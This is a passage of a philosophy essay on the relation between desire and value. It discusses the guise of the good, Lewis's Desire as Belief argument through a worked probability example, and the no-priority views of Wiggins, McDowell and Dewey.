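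Bramble's evidence comes from pleasure and pain. Babies care about these first, and most animals never care about anything else. Only humans, such as certain monks and yogis, manage to stop caring about them. Bramble thinks this is because pleasure and pain are the most obviously good and bad things. Even a simple mind can notice that something awful is happening when it is in pain, but it takes a sophisticated one to see value elsewhere or to conclude that pleasure doesn't matter. He adds that this would explain why consciousness was useful enough to survive. Creatures that felt pleasure and pain encountered things of value for the first time, got the idea of good and bad from them, and so became able to want things.

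A desire-first philosopher has a simpler explanation of the same facts. Some philosophers think a pleasant experience just is one that the person having it wants. If so, it is no surprise that all creatures want pleasure, and they don't have to notice that it is good in order to want it.

The salt rats are also a problem for Bramble, who holds that natural selection could not have produced creatures that wanted nutritious food directly, so it had to make the food pleasant and rely on their desire for pleasure. The rats rushed to the lever that signalled strong salt even though that taste had only ever disgusted them. Bramble would have to say that they expected it to be pleasant this time, with no past pleasure to base the expectation on.

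Bramble's account of love is also hard to accept. On his view, a mother wants her child to do well as a means to the world going better, but most mothers would say they want it for the child's sake.

Bramble answers the more familiar objections by separating wanting something from feeling like it, which means vividly anticipating pleasure or relief. A man who thinks he should see the dentist does want to go, though he doesn't feel like it. The squash player feels like hitting his opponent but may not want to. Bramble thinks that if the player does hit him, anger has briefly kept him from grasping how bad it is to injure someone. He explains temptation in a similar way. When Alex is on a diet and someone offers him chocolate cake, the more he imagines eating it, the less he can keep in mind why the diet matters, so willpower is a kind of concentration. This explanation is plausible for a moment's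 rage or a slice of cake, but less so for Mara, who can keep swiping for an hour while telling her sister on the phone that the clips are a waste of time.

Bramble's view would also change what is at stake between desire-first and value-first accounts of reasons. Suppose all our reasons come from our desires. If everyone's basic desire is for the good, then everyone has a reason to treat other people well, even if they don't care about them. A person's reasons would then depend on both desire and value. But this reconciles the two accounts only if nobody wants anything other than the good for its own sake, and the example of the mother makes that doubtful.

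### Wanting what is bad

Some people seem to want things because they are bad. Augustine stole pears as a boy and wrote that he "had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". Milton's Satan resolves to make evil his good. Stocker complained that nearly all philosophers had assumed that only the good attracts. David Velleman used Satan to test the thesis in a 1992 paper on the guise of the good.

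Anscombe had already suggested that the good Satan sees in evil might be "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Velleman replied that someone who pursues evil for the sake of such a good still loves the good, and is "a rather sappy Satan". He thought that a believer tries to get the facts right, but a person who wants something isn't trying to get its value right. A desire aims only at its own satisfaction, whether or not that would be good.

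Tenenbaum answers that if badness as such attracted Satan, then foul food, badly played music and boring afternoons should attract him a little, but he shows no interest in them. He seems to like *moral* badness, and it is easy to see how someone could find defiance or power in that. Similarly, the forbiddenness of the theft excited Augustine, who did not steal pears from himself or steal something heavy and useless. An exciting thing can seem good in one respect to a boy who knows that it is wrong.

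Raz prefers to treat Satan as an exception. He thinks that contrariness has an allure we can understand even though it gives Satan no reason to act. Others turn the thesis into a generalisation, like "birds lay eggs", which is true although many birds never lay any. Orsi's survey points out a problem with this. When a seagull lays no eggs, biologists can say what went wrong in its genes or surroundings, but it isn't clear what natural conditions a rational agent as such needs, or which of them Satan lacks.

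Kieran Setiya's example is more ordinary than that of Satan and harder to answer. A father runs out of a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. He can say, without contradiction, that he ran because of the danger and that the danger did not justify running. Setiya concludes that to act for a reason, a person only has to know what explains his action and need not think well of it.

Tenenbaum replies that two statements can both be true even if nobody could sensibly accept both about himself, the standard example being "It is raining and I don't believe that it is." But the comparison seems wrong here, because a man who said that about the rain would baffle us, while the father is easy to understand. A better reply is that being out of the fire looked overwhelmingly good to the father, and he is ashamed that he acted on that appearance of value.

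### Creatures with no idea of good

A baby wants milk and a dog wants to go out, and neither seems to have any idea of goodness. This is a serious problem for the thesis that wanting requires a belief about value. Raz can avoid it by applying the thesis only to intentions. Others have applied it only to adults, but then a baby's thirst and its mother's thirst are different kinds of state, although they look much alike.

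Jennifer Hawkins, drawing partly on developmental psychology, argues that babies have "evaluative impressions", so that when a baby reaches for a rattle, the reaching feels to it as if it makes sense. Bramble says something similar about animals, which he thinks have at most a hazy awareness that pain is awful. Tenenbaum's version requires the least. A toddler can believe that the dog is in the garden before she has any idea of truth, so she might take going outside to be good before she has any idea of goodness.

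But what does "taking to be good" then add to wanting? With belief, we can tell that the toddler takes something to be true because she gives up her belief when she looks into the garden and finds no dog. To show that she takes going outside to be good, and doesn't merely want to go, we would need some sign that she treats her desire as open to correction. For example, she might go out, find it cold and dull, and stop wanting to be there. Railton's account of how disappointment corrects desires describes that kind of sign. The account would fit older children and many animals better than a newborn that has never tasted milk.

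Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin start instead with what is good for a living thing, given the kind of thing it is. Hunting mice is good for a cat because cats are hunters, and a cat that hunts pursues its good without representing it as good. Human beings also pursue their good, but through their own idea of it. On this account, the cat is no exception to the guise of the good, because it pursues its good in the way open to an animal that can't think about what it is doing.

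### Is thinking a thing good an extra step?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether ordinary desires depend on things seeming good. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that people take "an extra step" if they go from wanting something to saying that it is good, because calling it good suggests that others could recognise it as good. Someone who wants her team to win need not suggest that. She need not even mean that winning would be good *for her*, since that involves her longer-term interests, and she may just want it now.

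Orsi finds a further argument in the same passage. Imagine a monk who places all the value in his life in his desire to live a spiritual and celibate life. He may still want sex. If wanting something meant finding value in it, he would also place some value in sex, and we could not describe him this way. So it must be possible to want something without finding it valuable.

A defender of the appearance view will say that sex appears good to the monk but that he doesn't judge it good. Orsi answers that an appearance of value is still a kind of evaluation, so the monk would face a conflict of values and not merely of motives. This seems too quick, because someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't have conflicting judgments about their length, even though one still looks longer. In the same way, the monk can find sex attractive without counting it as part of what makes his life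 valuable. Orsi grants that the argument isn't conclusive and says it mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who accept the guise of the good.

Williams's remark about immediate wants is harder to answer. Suppose that Tomas, walking home, wants to kick a stone. What good does he see in kicking it? One might say that it is good for him here and now, in a special sense that has no bearing on anyone else or on his future. Orsi objects that nobody had any use for this idea before it was needed to save the thesis. Tomas might instead say that kicking the stone is good because he finds it good, but then we can still ask what he finds good about it. He could more naturally say that it would be fun. Orsi would reply that even a passing pleasure counts as good for Tomas only because it makes his life go a little better, and that Tomas isn't thinking about his life. He isn't, but "fun" is a perfectly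 good answer to "what for?", and he can give it without thinking about his life.

Döring and Eker attack the thesis with further everyday examples. They state it strictly, as the claim that a person must evaluate a thing positively whenever she wants it. A man can want to tell a joke that he knows would be bad to tell. A woman can want to go to the kitchen for a drink without thinking anything favourable about it. Someone can want to see a film before deciding whether it is any good.

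Most of these cases have answers. The joke may be cruel, but it is funny, and that is something good about it. The man hasn't judged the film yet, but it looks promising to him. Raz would say the woman believes a drink would do her good, though she isn't thinking about it.

Their point about lasting desires is stronger. Romeo wants Juliet to be well even when he is in dreamless sleep. Nothing appears good to him then, so this desire can't be an appearance. Friedrich replies that a sleeping person's desire needs only the right link to moments when he consciously feels it. Stampe and Oddie could similarly say that Romeo is disposed to find Juliet's welfare good whenever he thinks about it. This is sensible, but it brings their view closer to its rivals. Smith says that Romeo has a disposition to act, Strawson says that he has a disposition to feel pleasure, and Stampe and Oddie would now say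 that he has a disposition to see something as good. He presumably has all three. Treating the last as basic has to rest on Quinn's argument that only an evaluation makes acting on a desire reasonable, which Döring and Eker have also given grounds for doubting.

Orsi suggests falling back on a looser thesis, that people must see good in enough of what they want for their lives to make sense, but not in all of it. Mara sees good in her piano, her sister and her sleep, but now and then she just wants to pop bubble wrap, without seeing any good in it. The looser thesis is easier to believe than the strict one, but it is less useful to value-first philosophers because it allows that some desires have nothing to do with value.

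### From seeming good to being good

Even if the strict thesis is true and everything a person wants seems good to them, it doesn't follow that anything *is* good. Whatever people believe seems true to them, but some beliefs, such as the belief in dragons, are false. It also doesn't follow that whatever is good is good independently of desire.

Orsi's survey reports that Tenenbaum and Raz think the thesis conflicts with desire-first accounts of value and of reasons. They argue that if we can understand wanting only as a response to apparent value, we can't explain value as whatever people want. This is a difficulty for anyone who says that "good" simply means "wanted". It also threatens those who appeal to ideal desires, since on the strict thesis even an ideal desire must depend on something's seeming good.

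But seeming good is different from being good, so desire could still come before value, even if it comes after the appearance of value. Mara can want to learn the piece because it seems good to her, even if it is good only because she would want to learn it on reflection.

To exclude this order, value-first philosophers have to show that things sometimes seem good because they are good.

Oddie treats desires as experiences of value, and Orsi's survey suggests that if Oddie is right, desires could hardly mislead us all the time. But people have had experiences that seemed to be of ghosts, and it doesn't follow that any of the ghosts were real. Oddie would need to show that value helps to produce the experience, as a tree helps to produce the sight of it, and calling desires experiences doesn't show that. Johnston has the same problem, because when he claims that feelings disclose appeal, he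 assumes that there is appeal to disclose.

Many people suspect that we think things valuable only because we want them and project our wants on to the world. Bramble argues that this can't be so if evaluation always comes before desire, and that it then becomes much more likely that we believe in value because we have encountered it. He is right that this would rule out one rival explanation, but others would remain, such as upbringing, imitation and natural selection, which Street appealed to. His best case is pain, because it is hard to believe that someone in agony is wrong to think that something bad is happening. But a desire-first philosopher can accept this and say that the agony is bad because the person so strongly wants it to stop.

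Boyle and Lavin offer more of an explanation. What is good for a cat doesn't depend on its opinions or desires, and a cat hunts because of its nature. If something similar held for people, their nature would explain both what is good for them and why it tends to seem good. But jealousy and cruelty seem to be as natural to people as friendship, so anyone defending this view would have to explain which parts of human nature determine what is good for people, and why, without just choosing the parts we already approve of. The guise of the good can't help with that, because jealous and cruel people also see something good in what they want.

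Tenenbaum's comparison with belief helps show what the value-first accounts are missing. When all goes well, a person believes that it is raining partly because it is raining. A value-first philosopher needs to explain Mara's desire partly by the goodness of the piece, which must account for something that her upbringing, her temperament and her sister's praise do not. None of these philosophers gives such an explanation in a form that a desire-first philosopher would have to accept.

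## Could a desire simply be a belief that something is good?

If whatever people want seems good to them, Mara's desire to learn the piece might just be her belief that learning it would be good. The squash player shows that this isn't true of everyone, since he wants to hit his opponent but doesn't believe that doing so would be good. But he isn't being rational, and the proposal might still be true of people who are.

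In the version of this proposal that Lewis called Desire as Belief, a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. He stated it to refute it, first in a 1988 paper and then more simply in a 1996 sequel, *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999). The sequel starts from Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which Lewis took to mean that people act to get what they want, given what they think is true. Desire as Belief asserts a necessary connection between beliefs and desires. According to *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004), Hume denied any such connection, even in a perfectly rational person.

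### Mara hears a hint

Suppose Mara has applied for a summer piano course. She doesn't know whether she got in, or whether getting in would be good, since the teacher may be a bully. She thinks the four possible combinations are equally likely, so she gives each a probability of 1/4.

A probability here measures how strongly she believes something, from 0 to 1. A place would be good in two of the four cases, so she believes to degree 1/2 that it would be good. A conditional probability measures how strongly she believes one thing supposing that another is true. We ignore the cases in which she has no place to find the probability that a place is good given that she has one. Two equally likely cases remain, and the place is good in one of them, so this probability is also 1/2.

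Lewis modelled desire with the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If something could turn out in several ways, its desirability is the average desirability of those ways, each weighted by its probability given that the thing happens. If a good place is worth 1 to Mara and a bad one 0, the desirability of a place is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 1/2. Her desire matches her belief, as Desire as Belief requires.

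Mara's sister knows whether Mara has a place and what the teacher is like. She will say only that Mara has a place, or that a place would be good, or both. This rules out the case in which Mara has no place and a place would not be good. By the standard rule for learning from evidence, the other three cases keep their relative probabilities, so each now has a probability of 1/3.

| | Before the hint | After the hint |
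|---|---|---|
| Has a place, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Has a place, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Has no place, but one would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Has no place, and one would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Belief that a place would be good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Desirability of a place | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A place would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so her belief rises to 2/3. But the hint removed no case in which she has a place, so good and bad are still equally likely among those cases, and the desirability of a place is still 1/2. Her desire and her belief no longer match, although she has reasoned correctly.

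The gap can be much larger. Suppose Mara had given a probability of only 0.1 to having a place and, independently, only 0.1 to a place being good. The hint would then have had a probability of 0.19. After hearing it, she would believe to degree 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, that a place would be good, while its desirability stayed at 0.1. So it doesn't help to say that desire and belief are only roughly equal. Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis's argument also works against the claim that they are merely proportional.

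Lewis's 1988 proof covered evidence that doesn't make anything certain. If Mara only half hears her sister, she might raise the probability of the hint from 0.75 to 0.9 instead of to 1. Her belief that a place would be good would rise to 0.6, but the desirability of a place would again stay at 1/2.

### The assumption behind the proof

The calculation assumed that a good place was worth 1 and a bad one 0, both before and after the hint. More generally, Lewis assumed that learning a fact does not change how desirable an outcome is, as long as the outcome is specified in every respect the person cares about.

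It follows that Mara would find a place just as desirable after learning that she has one. Its desirability is an average over the cases in which she has a place, and learning that she has one changes neither the value of those cases nor their relative probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) call this consequence Invariance in *Desire, expectation, and invariance*.

To follow Lewis's 1996 proof, suppose Desire as Belief holds both before and after Mara learns that she has a place. By Invariance, her desire for a place is the same at both times, so her belief that a place would be good must be the same too. But her belief afterwards is the conditional probability that a place is good given that she has one. Desire as Belief therefore requires the probability that a place would be good to equal this conditional probability, whatever else Mara may have learned, but the hint makes them unequal.

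A few states of mind avoid the conflict. If Mara were already certain that a place would be good, for example, the hint could not raise her belief any further. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* gives another proof against the thesis, showing that it can hold only for people who have no doubts or no preferences. A thesis about rational people in general can hardly be limited to them. Lewis thought that anyone who had to choose between Desire as Belief and the standard rule for learning should give up Desire as Belief.

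### Expected goodness

Desire as Belief has an odd implication even before anyone gives a hint. Mara is certain that a cup of tea would be good and only half sure that a place on the course would be, so she should want the tea twice as much. Lewis had simplified by ignoring degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, puts them back and holds that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as its expected goodness. If the tea is worth 1 for certain, and the place is worth 100 if it is good and 0 if not, the expected goodness of the tea is 1 and that of the place is 50.

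In Mara's case, a good place is again worth 1 and a bad one 0. The expected goodness of a place, given that she has one, is 1/2 both before and after the hint. This matches her desire, so the example doesn't refute this version. If we instead use her overall probability that a place would be good, we get 2/3 after the hint, which again fails to match her desire.

Lewis didn't object to the version that survives, which he called Desire by Necessity. In its simplest form, Mara's desire for a place should be as strong as her belief that something objectively good will happen, given that she has one. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, suggests why Lewis didn't try to refute it. Desire by Necessity implies that rational people with the same beliefs must all want the same things, and a committed follower of Hume would think this had no real chance of being true. The philosopher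 Huw Price had proposed that desire for a thing equals the belief that it is good given that it happens, and this belief also stays at 1/2 in the example. Lewis replied that Price's proposal was equivalent to Desire by Necessity.

Broome thinks that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept the expected-goodness thesis. It also suits Bramble's view that all desires come from wanting things to go better. But the thesis may have its own problem. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it is compatible with three other conditions that each seem reasonable only in trivial cases, so a defender has to reject at least one of those conditions.

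### What a place would do for her

After the hint, having a place would be some evidence that the teacher is a bully, because in the only remaining case where Mara has no place, a place would be good. But having a place wouldn't make the teacher a bully. If Mara wants a place for what the course would do for her, she might reasonably ignore this evidence and want the place to degree 2/3, which is also her degree of belief that it would be good.

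This is roughly how causal decision theory works. On that theory, an action's value depends on what the action would bring about, whereas on Jeffrey's it depends on what the action is evidence for. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an opponent of Hume could escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by claiming that the argument applies only to impossibly idealised people.

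Lewis himself accepted causal decision theory as a guide to choosing actions. He thought Jeffrey's theory was still the right measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, because winning a million dollars is desirable whether or not anyone can bring it about. That is true, but it doesn't show that Mara should want a place less because of what having one would be evidence for. The causal reply seems to be the natural one in her case, but it doesn't save the thesis in general, because Bradley and Stefánsson give a counterexample to Desire as Belief that also applies to causal versions.

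### Is the proof unsound?

Campbell accepts Invariance for the sake of argument but thinks Lewis made a different mistake. He argues that anyone who accepts Desire as Belief must also accept something that makes the conflict impossible.

His argument starts with the proposition that something good is the case. A rational person is certain that it would be good for this to be true, so by Desire as Belief she desires it to degree 1 and its opposite to degree 0. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the desirability of the world as she takes it to be, and it equals the probability that something good is the case. If she then supposes that she has a place, the average becomes the desirability of a place, and the probability becomes the probability that something good is the case given that she has one. Desire as Belief also equates the desirability of a place with her degree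 of belief that a place would be good, so that degree of belief must equal this conditional probability.

Campbell concludes that the belief that a place would be good was really conditional on Mara having one. If so, supposing again that she has a place cannot change the belief, and the belief and the desire can never diverge. He thinks Lewis begged the question by treating "Mara has a place" and "a place would be good" as independent claims that divide the possibilities into four cases.

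But the four cases seem to describe Mara's uncertainty well, since she may or may not have a place, and a place may or may not be good. Before the hint, the equality that Campbell derives holds in her case, because both sides are 1/2. After the hint, a place would be good in two of the three equally likely cases that remain, so her belief that a place would be good is 2/3. But the probability that something good is the case, given that she has a place, is still 1/2, so Campbell has to say that her belief stays at 1/2.

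Lewis can treat this as a further reason to reject Desire as Belief. In 1976 he argued that there is no systematic way to find, for any two claims, a third whose probability always equals the probability of the first given the second. If he was right, no claim could play the role Campbell gives to "a place would be good". Campbell replies that this differs from Lewis's original argument against Desire as Belief, and that philosophers dispute the 1976 result. Both points are fair, but the original thesis remains in doubt.

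Lewis's result rules out the equality only as a rule for every rational state of mind, so it can still hold for some people at some times. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Frederick, who wants to live in a world exactly as it ought to be and in no other kind. Frederick's degree of belief that something ought to be so could equal the conditional probability that he lives in such a world, given that the thing is so.

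### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis's proof assumes that "a place would be good" expresses the same claim before and after the hint. Hájek and Pettit reply that if what counts as good depends partly on a person's beliefs and desires, the sentence may express a different claim once those have changed. Her belief in the new claim may then match her desire, despite Lewis's proof.

The new claim would need a probability of 1/2 to match Mara's desire after the hint. But the three cases have a probability of 1/3 each, so every claim built from them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hájek and Pettit mention this kind of difficulty in a footnote. If a person has only finitely many degrees of belief, the strength of a desire may not match any of them.

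Adding a coin toss can fix the example. Each case then splits in two, with a probability of 1/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails. The new claim could be that a place would be good in the old sense and that either Mara has a place or the coin lands heads. Its probability is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and remains 1/2 given that she has a place. But nobody would call this the claim that a place would be good. Lewis foresaw this fix and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find some claim with the right probability.

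Hájek and Pettit answer that some established theories of ethics make "good" or "right" vary in this way for independent reasons. On one theory Moore discussed, a person who calls something good expresses the belief that she approves of it. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own estimate, so what is right for Mara depends on her probabilities.

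If calling the course good only reports approval, Mara and her sister can't disagree about it, just as Moore's two people couldn't disagree about the painting. Hájek and Pettit reasonably reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. But they show only that Lewis's proof doesn't apply to such theories. The theories must also make the degree of belief that something is good match the degree of desire for it. If Mara knows her own mind, she may be certain that she approves of having a place, although she wants one only to degree 1/2.

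### Does learning change what an outcome is worth?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance itself. They argue that it contradicts the standard form of Jeffrey's theory, which measures something's desirability by how welcome the news of it would be. It is no news that Mara either has a place or doesn't, so its desirability is fixed, and Jeffrey set it at zero. This desirability is also the average of the desirabilities of having a place and not having one, weighted by their probabilities. As Mara becomes more certain that she has a place, the average depends increasingly on the desirability of having one, which must therefore approach zero. An earlier draft of their paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), cites Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't already have.

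To test this on the example, suppose that missing out on a place is worth −1/2. The four cases are then worth 1, 0, −1/2 and −1/2, which average 0. The news of a place would be worth 1/2, which equals Mara's belief that a place would be good. After the hint, the three remaining cases average 1/6, so Mara already expects things to go a little better. The news of a place is now worth only 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, while her belief that a place would be good has risen to 2/3.

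So giving up Invariance blocks Lewis's proof but makes the mismatch in Mara's case worse. This fits the conclusion of Bradley and Stefánsson, who reject every version of Desire as Belief with only two levels of goodness. They defend Broome's thesis, and a form of Desire as Belief with many levels, provided that the content of claims about value is not fixed. Mara's case suggests why that content needs to vary. Before the hint, a good place was 1 better than she expected things to go, and a bad place was no better or worse. After it, a good place is 5/6 better than she expects, and a bad place is 1/6 worse. The average of 5/6 and −1/6 is 1/3, which is how much she would now welcome the news. Expected goodness still equals desire, but only if "good" means better than she currently expects.

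Whether Invariance is true seems to depend on what we mean by desire. Mara stops hoping for a place once she knows she has one, just as she can't want to acquire the piano she already owns. But she may value the place as much as before, and Lewis's argument needs only a measure of how much she values it. Stefánsson reports in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey and the philosopher James Joyce in effect assumed Invariance too.

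### The sense of "good" makes no difference

Nothing in the calculation depends on what makes a place good. Suppose that "a place would be good" means that it would satisfy the desires Mara has on reflection. The hint then raises her belief that it would satisfy them to 2/3, while the desirability of a place stays at 1/2. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the argument is therefore as awkward for subjectivists as for objectivists, unless the subjectivist denies that a rational person can be uncertain about what would satisfy her. This counts against Oddie, who thought that Lewis's 1988 argument, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value.

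They also argue that a follower of Hume could have accepted Desire as Belief. Smith, who defends Hume's account of motivation, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. On this reading, Hume denied only that the belief and the desire are the same state or that nobody could have one without the other.

The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether Mara wants a place because it would be good or whether it would be good because she wants it. It is compatible with Lewis's own theory, on which values are what we would want to want, and with Stampe and Oddie's view that a desire is an appearance of value. The hint should change Mara's belief because it is evidence about the course, but a place may look exactly as attractive to her as before, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we measure them. The theorem would be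 a problem for Stampe and Oddie only if they added that a thing always looks good to a rational person exactly as strongly as she believes it is good.

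## Could value and desire depend on each other, with neither first?

Lewis's theorem leaves open whether value or desire comes first, and Wiggins thought we need not choose. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), he read Aristotle as holding that we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round. In an endnote he added that this claim and Spinoza's apparently opposite one can both be true. We can want a thing because it seems good, and it can also seem good because we want it.

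Mutual dependence sounds odd because explanations usually run in one direction. If rain explains a puddle, the puddle doesn't explain the rain. But wanting a thing and thinking well of it can strengthen each other over time. Mara hears the piece, likes the opening and wants to play it. Because she wants to play it, she listens more closely and notices how the left hand echoes the tune. The piece now seems better to her, and she wants to play it more. Each step still has a one-way explanation, and someone who traced the steps back might find that either the liking or the wanting came first.

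Wiggins's claim is more interesting if it also holds at a single time. Desire and good opinion would then support each other like two playing cards leaning together, and if either slipped, both would fall. Taggart, in *Do we desire what is good*, gives an example of a desire that ends when a good opinion does. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet is drawn to Wickham because she believes he is honest and amiable, and she stops wanting him when she learns otherwise. The claim also requires a case in which the good opinion ends when the desire does. A man who has lost his passion for stamps may find that his albums no longer look special, although he has learned nothing new about stamps.

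Taggart also asks whether someone who finds a thing good because he desires it might be mistaken. Wiggins's remark is compatible with this, because in both directions it is about what *seems* good. It would be true of the collector even if stamps had never been worth collecting. To show that neither value itself nor desire is prior, a philosopher has to say something about what it is for a thing to be good.

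### Explaining "funny" both ways

Wiggins had tried to do this in *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life* (1976), where he wrote that we should treat "psychological states and their objects as equal and reciprocal partners". McDowell (1988) defended the idea in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, using the example of the comic. Simon Blackburn had asked whether we should regard the moral features of things as the parents of our sentiments or as their children, and McDowell replied that they might be siblings, with neither coming first.

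Suppose we explain "funny" by saying that a joke is funny if it amuses people. We then have to say what amusement is. It can't just be an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed or tickled. A laugh seems to count as amused because the person finds something funny. So our explanation of amusement uses the word we set out to explain.

We also can't explain what is funny without mentioning amusement. A pun, a pratfall and a pompous speech interrupted by hiccups have no shape, sound or subject in common. Someone who had never been amused couldn't learn to pick out funny things by studying their other features. We would have to explain that funny things are the ones that amuse people, or ought to.

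Nausea is different because a person can feel sick without having any idea of the nauseating, and we can explain "nauseating" as what tends to make people feel that way. McDowell's test is whether we can identify the response without using the idea of the feature. If we can, the response may come first; otherwise, there is no self-contained feeling for the mind to project onto the world.

Blackburn had said that it was unsurprising if our best words for a reaction were the ones we apply to things. McDowell answered that the best words need not be the only ones, but if they are, the image of projection explains nothing. He didn't claim to have shown that amusement can't be described in other words. An opponent might describe it as pleasure in a harmless surprise, with its own facial expressions. But that description would also fit delight at a conjuring trick, and it is hard to see how to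 exclude the trick without relying on our knowledge that it isn't funny.

Children seem to learn both ideas together. A three-year-old laughs at a riddle because the grown-ups are laughing, and would laugh just as hard if someone got the ending wrong. A few years later, she laughs because she gets the joke. McDowell suggested that learning to tell amusement from other laughter may be the same as coming to find some things comic.

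### Is the circle empty?

In *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, Rossi and Tappolet accept a circle of this kind for emotions in general. They hold that a person is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to her, and that admiration is appropriate when she is admirable. They call this an elucidation rather than an analysis, which would break the idea into simpler ones. Wiggins likewise thought that nobody has explained what value is without a "detour" through the sentiments.

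The circle would be no use to someone who had neither idea, but it can still teach us something. We can't explain buying without selling either, and a person who learns how the two are related learns something about both. The circle about "funny" rules out the view that funniness is like length, which a creature without a sense of humour could measure. It also rules out the view that whatever amuses most people is funny, because amusement can be inappropriate even when everyone shares it. Rossi and Tappolet emphasise a practical lesson of the circle, which is that we have nothing more basic to go on in finding out whether something is admirable or shameful than our responses and what we know about when to distrust them.

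The circle settles little about what makes things good, as their own view shows. They think we cannot grasp either idea without the other, but that admiration is appropriate *because* the person is admirable, which she would be whatever anyone felt. On this view, value comes first in fact, though not in our understanding.

McDowell wanted the facts about value and desire to be closer to equal too, and he compared values with colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that we can understand redness only through the way red things look to creatures with senses like ours. Yet a tomato stays red in a dark cupboard. In the same way, the piano piece might be beautiful on an evening when nobody cares to hear it, even though nobody could understand its beauty without some sense of what it is like to be moved by music.

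The comparison fails in one respect. If a tomato looks red to normal people in normal light, there is no further question whether it *deserves* to look red. But if everyone at a party laughs at a cruel remark, someone can still ask whether it was funny.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, found a tension in the comparison, which McDowell had used against J. L. Mackie. Mackie argued that objective values would be very strange things, since merely knowing about them would have to move people to act. According to López de Sa, McDowell on one reading defends the reality of values but doesn't adequately answer Mackie, and on another answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt. The tension arises because it is puzzling that what is good should move people if it stays the same however they respond, but if it changes with their responses, it looks less like something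 they discover. McDowell replied that a defender of objective values need not hold the "crazy idea" that goodness affects the desires of people who are blind to it. This seems right, but it limits the link between value and desire to people who already have the right sensibility, and a value-first philosopher could accept that link too.

Blackburn's more general complaint was that McDowell doesn't explain how finding things funny fits into the world that scientists describe. Saying that some jokes really are funny doesn't answer that question. McDowell agreed that the question is a good one, but thought the answer could explain our amusement and the funniness of jokes together, perhaps through human nature and upbringing. He also held that we can rank senses of humour by working out what is really funny, without a standard from outside humour. He admitted the danger that people with refined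 tastes might pass off their own preferences as discoveries, and he did not claim that we can always avoid it.

It is less clear that wanting passes his test. Robinson and Berridge saw their salt-starved rats rush to the lever and could tell that they wanted salt, without supposing that the rats had any idea of the good. Thirst also seems more like nausea than like amusement. Mara's wish to play the piece *well* is different, because nobody could say what she wants without some idea of good playing. So the no-priority view is more plausible for desires that involve a standard than for desire in general, unless Tenenbaum is right that even a thirsty animal takes drinking to be good.

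### Dewey's process

The American philosopher John Dewey described how desires come to involve standards. In his account, valuing develops from unreflective enjoyment into judgment and back again.

Mara's piano playing can illustrate the stages. At first she picks out the opening by ear, just because she enjoys it. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes Dewey's phrase for this stage, "a dumb, formless experience of a thing as a good". Mara isn't yet asking whether playing is worthwhile, and has no reason to.

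Then the left hand has to leap further than she can manage, and a neighbour bangs on the wall. Dewey held that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter", which may be a change in the person as well as in her surroundings. She might just slam the lid without thinking. But if she stops to think, she imagines something that would end the trouble, such as playing the piece at her sister's birthday in June. Dewey called this an end-in-view. It is part of her present thinking, a plan that guides what she does next, and she can change it as she goes.

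Next she considers the means and what would follow from using them. She would have to stop watching clips at midnight and practise for forty minutes every morning, when the neighbour is out, and her wrist might not stand that much practice. As she thinks about this, her desire changes, and she decides to learn only the slow middle section and play it properly. If she carries out the plan, she gains a new enjoyment, which may later run into an obstacle. When similar troubles recur, people form habits and general ideas of what is worth aiming at, and the next inquiry starts from those.

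Railton's account of how disappointment corrects desires applies once a person has got what she wanted, while Dewey's also covers what she can learn by thinking beforehand. Dewey illustrated why this matters with Charles Lamb's comic essay about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, people find that they like the taste, and they start burning down houses to get more of it. Dewey thought nobody can judge what roast pork is worth as an end while ignoring what is destroyed to produce it. Perry could agree that burning houses frustrates many interests. Dewey also thought that a sensible person who saw this destruction would stop wanting pork produced that way and start wanting an oven.

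The fact that Mara wants to play therefore raises the question of whether playing is desirable, but doesn't answer it. Her answer can change what she wants, but it also depends on her wants, because without them she would face no obstacle and have no problem to judge.

Eames found a gap in Dewey's account of how enjoyment turns into judgment. In some places Dewey wrote that enjoyment passes "insensibly" into appraisal, and in others that a felt shock starts inquiry. If enjoying and judging are entirely separate, Dewey has to explain how a judgment about value could match a value already present in the enjoyment. If they differ only in degree, valuing seems to be either all feeling or all thought. In 1949 Dewey said that they are phases of one development and that he had earlier separated them too sharply. This is a reasonable description of Mara, who wants to play throughout, at first without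 thinking and later with a plan.

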